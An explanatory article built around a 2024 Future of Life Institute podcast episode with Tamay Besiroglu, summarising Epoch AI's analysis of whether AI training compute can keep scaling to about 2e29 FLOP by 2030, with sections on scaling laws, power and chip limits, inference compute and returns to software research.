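# Tamay Besiroglu on AI in 2030: the Future of Life Institute podcast on scaling, automation and agents

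## The episode and its starting point, the growth of computing power

*Tamay Besiroglu on AI in 2030* is an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, about 90 minutes long and dated 11 October 2024. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies, including AI. Gus Docker, the podcast's host and director, talks with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, about scaling, automation and the likely state of AI at the end of the decade. The conversation starts from *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a report Epoch AI had published two months earlier.

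The episode has ten chapters. The first two cover the importance of scaling and how capable AI systems will be in 2030. The next chapters cover agents, reasoning and planning; the automation of coding and mathematics; the uncertainty of investing in AI; and the gap between investment and returns. The later ones cover the balance of compute, software and data; the returns to software research; and the limits to expanding compute. The longest chapter, at 17 minutes, is about the computing a model does while it answers a question.

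Besiroglu co-founded Epoch in 2022, according to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025). Epoch is a non-profit that measures the resources going into AI and forecasts the technology's effects. On Epoch AI's podcast, *Epoch After Hours*, Besiroglu said the group set out to fill a gap between academics, who studied narrow questions carefully, and people interested in the big picture, who argued loosely by analogy with evolution or the human brain. In his own research before the episode, some of it with an MIT affiliation, he mostly measured the sources of AI progress and checked other people's scaling formulas. He later left Epoch to co-found the company Mechanize, which Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced on 17 April 2025.

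### Training compute and scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Totals are usually written in shorthand such as 2e25, which means 2 followed by 25 zeros. Scaling means improving models by using more training compute, with larger models and more data.

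On the Epoch AI podcast, Besiroglu divided the history of training compute into two periods. From about 1950 until deep learning took off, compute doubled every 18 to 24 months, roughly the pace of Moore's law. After that it grew four- or fivefold every year. The Epoch AI report puts the current rate at about 4x a year, faster than the peak rates for mobile phone adoption (2x a year in the 1980s) and human genome sequencing (3.3x a year between 2008 and 2015).

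Developers would hardly have kept this up without some assurance that it pays, and scaling laws supplied much of it. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that error falls as a power law in all three, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The version in widest use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and takes its name from their model Chinchilla:

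$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, averaged over the text. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next. The second term is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the third is the penalty for finite training data. The exponents α and β determine how fast these penalties shrink. With α near 0.35, increasing the number of parameters a hundredfold reduces the size penalty to about a fifth.

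Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of any increase in compute on model size. With ten times the compute, they would make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For the same compute, it beat the earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, on a wide range of tasks. The 20-to-1 rule minimises only training loss, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers now often train small models on far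 more text than the rule advises, because small models are cheaper to run.

### The correction to Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best balance in three ways, and the third, which involved fitting the formula above, disagreed with the other two. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to find out why. They did not have the original data, so they read the position and colour of every dot from the graphics file of a published chart and converted these into model size, compute and loss. They fitted the same formula to 240 of the recovered training runs and got different values.

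| Quantity | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| *E*, the floor | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best tokens per parameter, at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

There were two faults. The 2022 paper rounded β to 0.28, which alone inflates the data penalty by about 13% at a typical data set size of 100 billion tokens. The fitting software also averaged the errors over the training runs instead of summing them, so it stopped before reaching the best fit, as the original team confirmed. Stopping early also explained some strangely precise error bars, which would have required about 600,000 training runs to justify, according to the replication.

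The correction changed the formula but not the practical advice to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. The old values implied 70, which contradicted the way Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla itself, while the new values agree with 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, later found that the reported parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio stays near 20 whichever count one uses. For training runs of 1e26 FLOP or more, however, Besiroglu and colleagues could not rule out any ratio between 4 and 40.

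### How much of the progress came from compute

A scaling law shows that more compute lowers the loss when the method stays the same. In practice methods improve too, so the claim that scaling drives progress means that added compute contributed more than better methods. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two contributions. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with scores on three standard text collections, and added time to the Chinchilla formula. In their version, better methods multiply the effective size of the model and its data by a factor that grows every year. They estimated the rate of growth by fitting the formula to the models' scores.

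They found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Between 2014 and 2023, improvements in methods were equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute. Actual compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, accounting for a little under two-thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. A second calculation, based on each factor's average contribution to the improvement between pairs of models, put the share from scaling at 60–95% and the share from algorithms at 5–40%.

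Even these wide ranges are uncertain. No pair of models in the data shows a 22,000-fold saving. New methods and bigger budgets tended to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate. Some methods also help only at large scale. For example, Ho and colleagues estimate that the Chinchilla rule, itself an algorithmic improvement, gave a two- to fourfold saving for the largest models of the time. The study covers only next-token prediction and leaves out everything developers do after pretraining, such as fine-tuning a model on worked problems or prompting it to reason step by step.

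Besiroglu's own estimate accounts for some of what the study omits. In the Epoch AI podcast, he first summarised the group's research as attributing "over 50%" of the variation in performance to pretraining compute. His colleague Jaime Sevilla then asked him to divide AI's recent success among pretraining compute, inference compute, data and algorithms. Besiroglu attributed "probably close to 50%" to pretraining compute and the rest to algorithms and data quality, with post-training as an important component. It makes sense that compute's share drops when the question widens from how well a model predicts text to how useful it is. A note in the Epoch AI report also says that the relative importance of compute is less clear once post-training is included.

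### From GPT-2 to GPT-4, and from GPT-4 to 2030

The report's central forecast extrapolates from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, which took about 4e25 FLOP to train. Fourfold annual growth for six years would multiply that by 4,096, giving 1.6e29 FLOP. Epoch AI uses slightly more precise figures, 3.8e25 FLOP and 4.1x a year, and gets 1.8e29. Both results round to 2e29 FLOP in 2030, provided that power, chips, data and communication delays allow it.

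The report estimates that GPT-2, from 2019, took about 2e21 FLOP to train and GPT-4, from 2023, about 2e25, which is 10,000 times more. A run of 2e29 would be 10,000 times larger again. Epoch AI infers that the decade might end with advances as drastic as those between GPT-2's rudimentary text and GPT-4's problem-solving. The second jump would be slower, because the first took four years, with compute growing tenfold a year, and at 4x a year the same increase would take more than six and a half years.

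The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a partial test of whether an equal jump in compute brings an equal jump in ability. The table applies it to idealized models at the three compute budgets, with 20 training tokens per parameter. The real GPT-2 and GPT-4 differed from these models.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e21 FLOP | 4.1 billion | 82 billion | 2.249 | 0.432 |
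| 2e25 FLOP | 410 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.901 | 0.084 |
| 2e29 FLOP | 41 trillion | 820 trillion | 1.833 | 0.016 |

Each jump divides the avoidable part of the loss by about five, but the first lowers the loss by 0.35 and the second by only 0.07. The last row also lies far outside the range of the data used for the fit. The largest models in that data had about 16 billion parameters, roughly 2,500 times fewer than the 2030 model would have, and the standard error on the floor alone is 0.03, nearly half of the second drop. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises treating any such law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another.

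The second jump does not necessarily matter less. Loss is an average over all tokens, and the digit that makes a calculation right or wrong counts no more than a comma, so a model can gain a great deal of skill while its average loss barely changes. The corrected formula predicts losses of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, a difference of under 0.03, yet Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The predicted drop in loss from 2e25 to 2e29 FLOP is more than twice the gap between those two models. The formula has no term for tasks, so it cannot predict how many exam points that drop would add or whether it would let a model carry out a month-long project.

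The inference therefore rests mainly on one precedent, the enormous growth in ability when compute last grew 10,000-fold, between 2019 and 2023. But pretraining methods also improved in those four years. At the central rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, that improvement was worth about another factor of 50 in compute, not counting post-training. A 2030 model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute but no better methods could well disappoint. If methods instead keep improving at the same rate from 2023 to 2030, they add a factor of about 1,000, and the second jump is much larger than the first. Given the confidence interval on the halving time, that factor could be anywhere from about 60 to about 400,000, a far wider range than the difference between compute growing 4x and 4.1x a year would produce.

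## Whether training runs can keep growing until 2030

Epoch AI argues mainly that a 2e29 FLOP training run will be physically possible by 2030. This does not mean that somebody will pay for it, or that one enormous run will be the best use of the money. The cluster of chips would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI does not try to settle whether companies will invest that much.

Epoch AI considers four limits: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data, and latency, the delay between training steps that must run in sequence. For each, it estimates a range with an 80% chance of containing the largest run the limit would allow in 2030. It assumes that a run lasts two to nine months and that one company can use only 10–40% of the power and chips available for AI. The last column below gives the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale.

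| Limit | Largest run in 2030 | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP | 2e29 |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP | 7e29 |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP | 3e30 |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP | 2e31 |

The tightest limit determines how large training runs can get. That limit is probably power, followed by chips. The middle of the power range is 2e29, the same as the forecast. If the range is roughly symmetric, power alone makes the chance of reaching 2e29 about even, and the other limits can only lower it. In its introduction, Epoch AI calls a run of this size "very likely" possible, which is stronger than the range supports. But the power estimate is deliberately cautious, since it assumes that nobody builds more than utilities and analysts already forecast.

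### Power

The power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 W. The rest of the server and the network nearly double that, and cooling and power distribution add another 20%, for a total of about 1,700 W per chip. The whole cluster therefore needed 27 MW. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expects three changes to reduce the power it needs:

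- Better chips, 4x. Operations per unit of energy rose 1.28x a year between 2010 and 2024, and six more years at that rate give a little over 4x.
- 8-bit arithmetic, 2x. Meta trained Llama with 16-bit numbers, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit ones.
- Longer training, 3x. Runs have lengthened by about 20% a year. Llama's took 72 days, so the 2030 run would take about 216.

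Together, these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would then need about 208 times as much power as Llama (5,000 / 24), or 5.7 GW, which Epoch AI rounds to 6 GW.

Training for longer spreads the same work over more days, so fewer chips have to run at once, but it doesn't save energy. At full power for 216 days, the run would consume about 29 terawatt-hours, only 0.7% of the electricity the United States generated in 2023. The difficulty is supplying several gigawatts to one developer at the same time, when even a large aluminium smelter uses no more than about one gigawatt.

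The next table shows how much power the run needs if one of the expected changes fails to happen.

| Case | Combined saving | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| All three changes happen | 24x | 5.7 GW |
| Training stays at 16 bits | 12x | 11 GW |
| Training still takes 72 days | 8x | 17 GW |
| Chips become no more efficient | 6x | 23 GW |
| None of the changes happens | 1x | 136 GW |

Developers have a good reason to keep runs short, because better methods and chips become available during a long run. Elsewhere in the report, Epoch AI expects runs to stay under six months unless progress slows. A six-month run would need 6.7 GW, so this inconsistency matters little.

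Epoch AI's central estimate is that US data center capacity will grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary uses such as internet services would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company has a third of that and devotes 80% of its share to a single run, the run gets about 8 GW. That is enough for the 6 GW run, but it would fall short if any one of the three savings failed completely.

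The 30 GW estimate for AI is the difference between two much larger numbers, so it depends heavily on how fast data center capacity grows. If capacity grows 10% a year instead of 15%, AI would have about 11 GW and the largest training run about 3 GW. At 20% a year, AI would have 59 GW and the largest run 15 GW. Epoch AI's full range for the largest run is 2 to 45 GW.

Companies could also pay for new power plants. Epoch AI estimates that building and running gas plants would add about 40% to the cost of the chips in 2030, which a developer already spending hundreds of billions might accept. Time is a bigger obstacle than cost. A gas plant takes less than two years to build, but a new transmission line takes about ten, and new plants wait five years on average for a grid connection.

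It would be hard to power the whole run from a single campus. Epoch AI expects the largest campuses to have 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and even a 5 GW campus would need about 300 days to reach 2e29 FLOP. Developers can draw on more power by splitting a run among several sites on different parts of the grid. Each site processes its share of a batch of text, and the sites combine the resulting updates to the model's parameters before the next batch begins. If the sites were spread around an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre, the signals' travel time would add only about 0.11 seconds per batch.

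The volume of data is more of a problem. Exchanging updates to a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds over a single 2024 switch, which would cap a run at 3e28 FLOP. Epoch AI expects developers to use many faster switches in parallel by 2030, raising the cap to between 3e29 and 2e31 FLOP.

### Chips, data and latency

A run of 2e29 FLOP would occupy 16 million H100s for six months at 40% of their top speed. Future chips will be faster, so Epoch AI measures chip supply in H100-equivalents. If one developer can get a fifth of the supply, the total would have to be close to 100 million H100-equivalents. Projected H100 shipments for 2024 were 1.5 to 2 million.

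The chip industry has plenty of silicon wafers for training runs to keep growing. The H100s projected for 2024 needed only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. The bottlenecks are high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processors. Epoch AI uses the manufacturers' plans for both to project that the number of AI chips will grow 30–100% a year. Its median projection would provide enough chips for a run of 9e29 FLOP, over four times the forecast, so power would limit training runs before chips do. Chip production might be harder than power to expand quickly, though, because few companies can make the chips.

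A training run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens of data under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains around 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a run of 8e28 FLOP. Images and video could make up the difference. They would add about 400 trillion tokens if each image or second of video counts as 22 tokens, but the report gives a plausible range of 2 to 290 tokens for each.

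Uncertainty about the number of tokens also grows when converted into compute, because more data calls for a proportionally larger model. A fiftyfold range in tokens becomes a range of more than three-thousandfold in FLOP. The low end, 6e28 FLOP, is below the low end for chips, so data could become the tightest limit if images and video do little to improve a model's reasoning.

Another possible source is synthetic data, which models generate. It works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. For instance, a model can write many versions of a program, and the developer can keep those that pass a set of tests. Epoch AI considers a case where an older model generates data for a new model trained with ten times as much compute. If the older model uses ten times as much compute on each answer, by reasoning step by step, its answers should be about as good as those of a model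 trained with ten times the compute. Producing the data then takes about as much compute as training on it, so the total compute required roughly doubles.

Epoch AI called this calculation very speculative and left synthetic data out of its range. Imperfect checking could limit the gains, and a model trained on too much machine-written text might get worse. In *AI in 2030* (2025), a later report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI is more confident that data will not stop scaling before 2030, partly because training models to reason produces synthetic data.

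Latency would limit training even if chips were unlimited. Each batch passes through the model's layers in order, forward and then backward, and the next batch can't start until the parameters are adjusted. Each layer takes at least 110 microseconds when the chips sit in one server, and about 400 when thousands of chips share the work. Larger models have more layers and train on more text, so the delays add up. Developers can process more text in each batch, but beyond a certain batch size this hardly speeds up learning. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of this limit, 3e30 FLOP, is 15 times the forecast, so latency is unlikely to matter before 2030.

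### Chips, power and lead times since 2024

Chip production has since grown at a rate towards the upper end of the forecast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. This includes improvements in the chips, while the 30–100% in the forecast refers only to their number. The forecast also assumed that new chips would become 44% faster every year, so the comparable range is 1.9x to 2.9x. With that improvement in speed, growth of 2.5x a year corresponds to chip production rising about 74% a year.

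At this rate of growth, if energy efficiency keeps improving at 1.28x a year, each year's new chips will need nearly twice as much power as the previous year's. The 2024 report's central estimate was that AI power capacity in the United States would grow only 47% a year, and Bogaart and colleagues find that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone there. Unless power capacity grows faster than that estimate, some chips will have to wait for power or go to other countries.

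The largest sites were nevertheless ahead of the forecast in 2025. Steady growth from Llama's 27 MW in 2024 to 5.7 GW in 2030 would require about 230 MW by the end of 2026. Colossus, a cluster built by Elon Musk's xAI, already needed around 300 MW, according to an Epoch AI essay on lead times. The data center company Crusoe was aiming for 1.2 GW at its campus in Abilene, Texas, by 2026.

The essay's main argument is that each further step will have a longer lead time, the time between planning a project and using the result. A company can rent a modest number of chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data center takes one to two years, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. At around $300 billion, the industry may need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Overall, a tenfold increase in computing capacity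 adds about a year to the lead time.

Investors who want to see returns from one step before paying for the next will therefore have to wait longer each time. In mid-2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing capacity, and that was growing 2.2x a year. On that trend it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI estimates that lead times would delay this until about 2035. The size of the delay is uncertain. For example, xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, and strong government backing could speed up other projects. But a cluster for a 2e29 FLOP run is expensive enough that it may require new factories, and companies would have to commit to those by about the end of 2026 for them to help by the end of 2030.

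Training runs can grow faster than the total supply of chips for a while by using a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* puts that share at 2.5% for a leading run in 2025 and projects that total capacity will grow 2.3x a year. If runs grow 4x a year, a single run in 2030 would occupy about 40% of the world's leading AI chips. If runs also get 20% longer every year, the share falls to 16%. These figures just fit within the 2024 report's estimate that one run could get 16–40%. At 5x a year, which is also plausible according to the newer report, the share would be 49% with longer runs and an impossible 121% without them.

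### The runs developers have actually made

If training compute grows 4.1x a year from Llama 3.1 405B, the largest run will use about 1e27 FLOP by the end of 2026. A 300 MW cluster of H100s could complete that run in about 80 days, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of top speed. The hardware for such a run has existed since 2025.

Anthropic has mostly trained its models with much less. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. The figure includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Outside estimates have often been too high. These disclosures accompanied Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, published on 4 December 2026 by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. *Measuring model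 capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) replies to OpenAI's proposal that laboratories use this measure to pace AI development. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 covered the compute disclosures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

A run of 1e26 FLOP is a tenth of what the trend implies, and 100,000 H100s could finish it in about two weeks. Anthropic could afford much more. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes the small runs to rapid algorithmic progress but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments and synthetic data need so much of it. Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever making a run above 1e26 FLOP.

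"Most" allows for exceptions, and the forum member Vladimir Nesov suggests in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Nesov uses a figure of 3e26 FLOP for Fable 5 and guesses 1.5e27 for the model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. Both numbers are informed guesses based partly on Anthropic's prices. If they are right, Anthropic's largest run of 2026 was about a third of the size the trend implies, and its next one will be back on trend. Other developers may have made larger runs than Anthropic.

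The trend itself may be unreliable. Meta published the details of Llama 3.1, but the figures for GPT-4 and many other models are outside estimates because their developers disclose little. If outsiders have overestimated other companies' training runs, as they did Anthropic's, the largest runs have been growing by less than 4x a year.

A training run of 2e29 FLOP can be feasible even if developers choose smaller ones, because the supply of power and chips sets the limit. But smaller runs weaken the case for expecting one that large, which assumes that developers will keep making runs nearly as large as their resources allow because larger runs bring the best returns. In 2026 Anthropic had far more compute than in any previous year, yet it advanced the frontier with runs well below the largest it could have made. A developer in that position may prefer to use additional compute for research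 or for serving customers.

How fast runs must grow to reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030 also depends on the starting point. Starting from 1e27 FLOP at the end of 2026, they must grow 3.8x a year. Starting from 3e26, they must grow 5.1x a year, and from 1e26, 6.7x, which is well above the historical rate of 4–5x.

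## More computing per answer, and better algorithms

Developers can also improve a model without a larger training run, by using more computing for each answer or by finding better methods of training and running it.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Inference-time compute is the number of operations a trained model uses to answer a question or do a task. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of the number needed to train on a token. A model with 410 billion parameters, the optimal size for a 2e25 FLOP training run under the Chinchilla rule, therefore needs about 8e14 FLOP to generate a 1,000-token answer.

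A model uses more compute when it reasons at length before answering. It writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and each step becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next. This lets it break a problem into parts and try another approach when one fails. A developer can also have the model answer the same question many times. The answers differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random, and the developer keeps the most common answer or the one that scores best on some check.

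Repeated attempts help most when answers are easy to check. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem once in a hundred tries. A hundred independent tries have a 63% chance of including a correct program, a thousand almost certainly include one, and tests can identify it. Nobody has such a test for a business plan, and a majority vote helps little when good answers are that rare.

OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length, a month before the episode. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes training it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the approaches that succeed. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students, the earlier GPT-4o solved 9% of problems in a single attempt and 13% by majority vote among 64 attempts. The new model solved 74% in a single attempt, 83% by majority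 vote, and 93% when a learned scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. Since voting helped GPT-4o so little, most of the jump must have come from the new training and the longer reasoning it produced.

A version of o1 with extra training in programming also tried the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, selected from many candidates. Choosing the submissions at random would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, without a selection method, because the contest's grader checked the submissions.

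OpenAI also published charts showing o1's accuracy rising smoothly with more training and more thinking time. The charts' compute axes are logarithmic, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many enthusiasts misread such charts. A straight line on one means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by the same factor.

### The exchange rate with training

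On Epoch AI's podcast, Besiroglu said that 100 times more inference compute gives roughly the same gain as 10 times more pretraining compute. He was recalling a 2023 Epoch study by Villalobos and Atkinson, and thought that o1 had "really validated" it. The o1 release showed that longer reasoning works, but it included no comparison with a model that had more pretraining, so it could not confirm the 100-to-10 ratio.

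Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces the study's estimates for each technique, which were originally given in powers of ten. Each row of the table gives the largest factor by which a developer can increase one kind of compute while reducing the other and keeping performance the same.

| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
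| Repeated attempts, cheap checking | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |
| Repeated attempts, expensive checking | 10x | 28x |
| Tree search, as in game-playing programs | 40x | 40x |
| Removing unneeded parameters | about 10x | about 10x |
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16x | 5x |

Besiroglu's rate matches the first row, because a millionfold increase in inference for a thousandfold increase in training is 100 for 10, applied three times. When checking is expensive, the rate is better, at 28 for 10, but the gains stop at that tenfold increase. Checkable tasks gain most because the trade continues for much longer, even though each step takes more inference. As a general rule, Villalobos and Atkinson suggested somewhat more than 10 for 10. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord reads the same literature as showing that ten times more inference is often worth 3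 to 10 times more pretraining, so Besiroglu's figure is at the cautious end.

Whether a larger training run or longer answers would take less compute overall depends on how often people use the model. A developer who wants the benefit of a tenfold larger training run can train with 2e26 FLOP instead of 2e25, or keep the smaller model and let it generate 100,000 tokens per answer instead of 1,000. The table gives the total compute for training and answers, accounting for the larger model's use of more compute per token.

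| Number of answers | 10x the training | 100x the tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0e26 FLOP | 2.0e25 FLOP |
| 1 billion | 2.0e26 FLOP | 1.0e26 FLOP |
| 10 billion | 2.3e26 FLOP | 8.4e26 FLOP |

For a single answer, the longer reasoning adds only 8e16 FLOP, about two billion times less than the larger run adds. Longer reasoning uses less computing in total until about 2.3 billion answers, when the two are equal. A popular product reaches that number quickly. Epoch AI cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company was generating 100 billion tokens a day. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that makes 2.3 billion answers in 23 days. Developers can avoid much of this computing by saving long reasoning for hard questions. The calculation also leaves out the extra computing needed to process very long texts. Including it would favour the larger run.

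At Besiroglu's rate, the plan that uses the least compute spends two-thirds of it on training and one-third on inference. Compared with an even split of 150 units each, this plan uses 26% more compute for training and 37% less for inference, which lowers the total from 300 units to 283 with the same performance. A developer that expects heavy use can go further and train a smaller model for longer. In an example from *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), replacing a 13-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one saves 17% of the total compute across two trillion tokens of use.

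Recent data fit the exchange rate fairly well. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares benchmark results from models trained with different amounts of compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one group of models needed 111,300 tokens, and a group with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many, though the article gives the ratio as 10 to the power 1.4, or about 25. Smaller models also use fewer operations per token, so the ratio in FLOP is probably lower. The models also differed in training methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of compute.

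In the same data, scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, although that number has generally risen. The gains also depended on the task. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger had taken nine times more compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, a test of using software tools in conversation, the smaller model gained more. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise limits the trade between training compute and computing per answer to a range that is often a few orders of magnitude. Longer reasoning can therefore achieve some of a larger training run's gains earlier, but it can't replace unlimited growth in training.

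Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell where gains in ability come from, because it adds ability after pretraining and also makes long reasoning more useful. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four measures of ability.

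### Returns to software research

Reinforcement learning for reasoning was one large advance, but Besiroglu thinks most algorithmic progress comes from many small ones. On Epoch AI's podcast, he said these average out over a year into a fairly smooth trend. How fast algorithms can improve depends on how much progress each increase in research effort yields, and on whether AI can supply that effort.

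Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a formula from the economics of growth:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

*A* is the level of software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of compute, and *R* is research effort. The left side is the growth rate of *A*, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much faster progress goes with more effort, and is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β = 1, doubling *A* halves its growth rate unless research effort increases.

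The returns to software research are r = λ/β. With r = 1.5, if research effort grows 10% a year, software eventually improves about 15% a year. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software lets them run more AI researchers. *R* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to *A* to the power λ − β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. The next table uses β = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months.

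| λ (and r) | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 75 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. In the first row, the doubling time shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. That can't happen, so the formula must fail at some point, but even a few years of such growth would be enormous. People call this possibility a software-only singularity or intelligence explosion.

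Erdil and colleagues estimated r in five fields. The ranges are 90% intervals, except for chess, where the standard error is 0.15.

| Field | Software efficiency doubled every | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (the program Stockfish) | | 0.83 | |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
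| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. It is the only field with an estimate below 1, though not significantly below. The estimate depends heavily on the method. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

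Each of the other estimates uses a single average rate of progress and measures effort by the number of publishing authors. The SAT estimate is the highest and the only one whose range is entirely above 1, but its basis is especially weak. Its two-year doubling comes from combining Moore's law with a remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The vision and reinforcement-learning estimates measure how efficiently a model learns, while the feedback loop depends on how efficiently AI systems that do research can run. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* therefore gives most weight to chess and does not treat the results as strong evidence for a singularity. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, still uses 1.25 as its starting value, with wide uncertainty.

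### Whether compute would hold AI researchers back

The main objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu gave three reasons for this view. First, software in general has improved about as fast as hardware, and progress in AI software sped up when growth in compute did. Second, new methods come mostly from laboratories with many chips. Third, several of the most important methods, including the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and the Chinchilla rule, were ways to make better use of compute. Ege Erdil, Besiroglu's co-author and co-founder at Mechanize, added that a shortage of either talent or compute can hold back a laboratory. The main question is how far software can improve before a fixed stock of chips becomes the limit.

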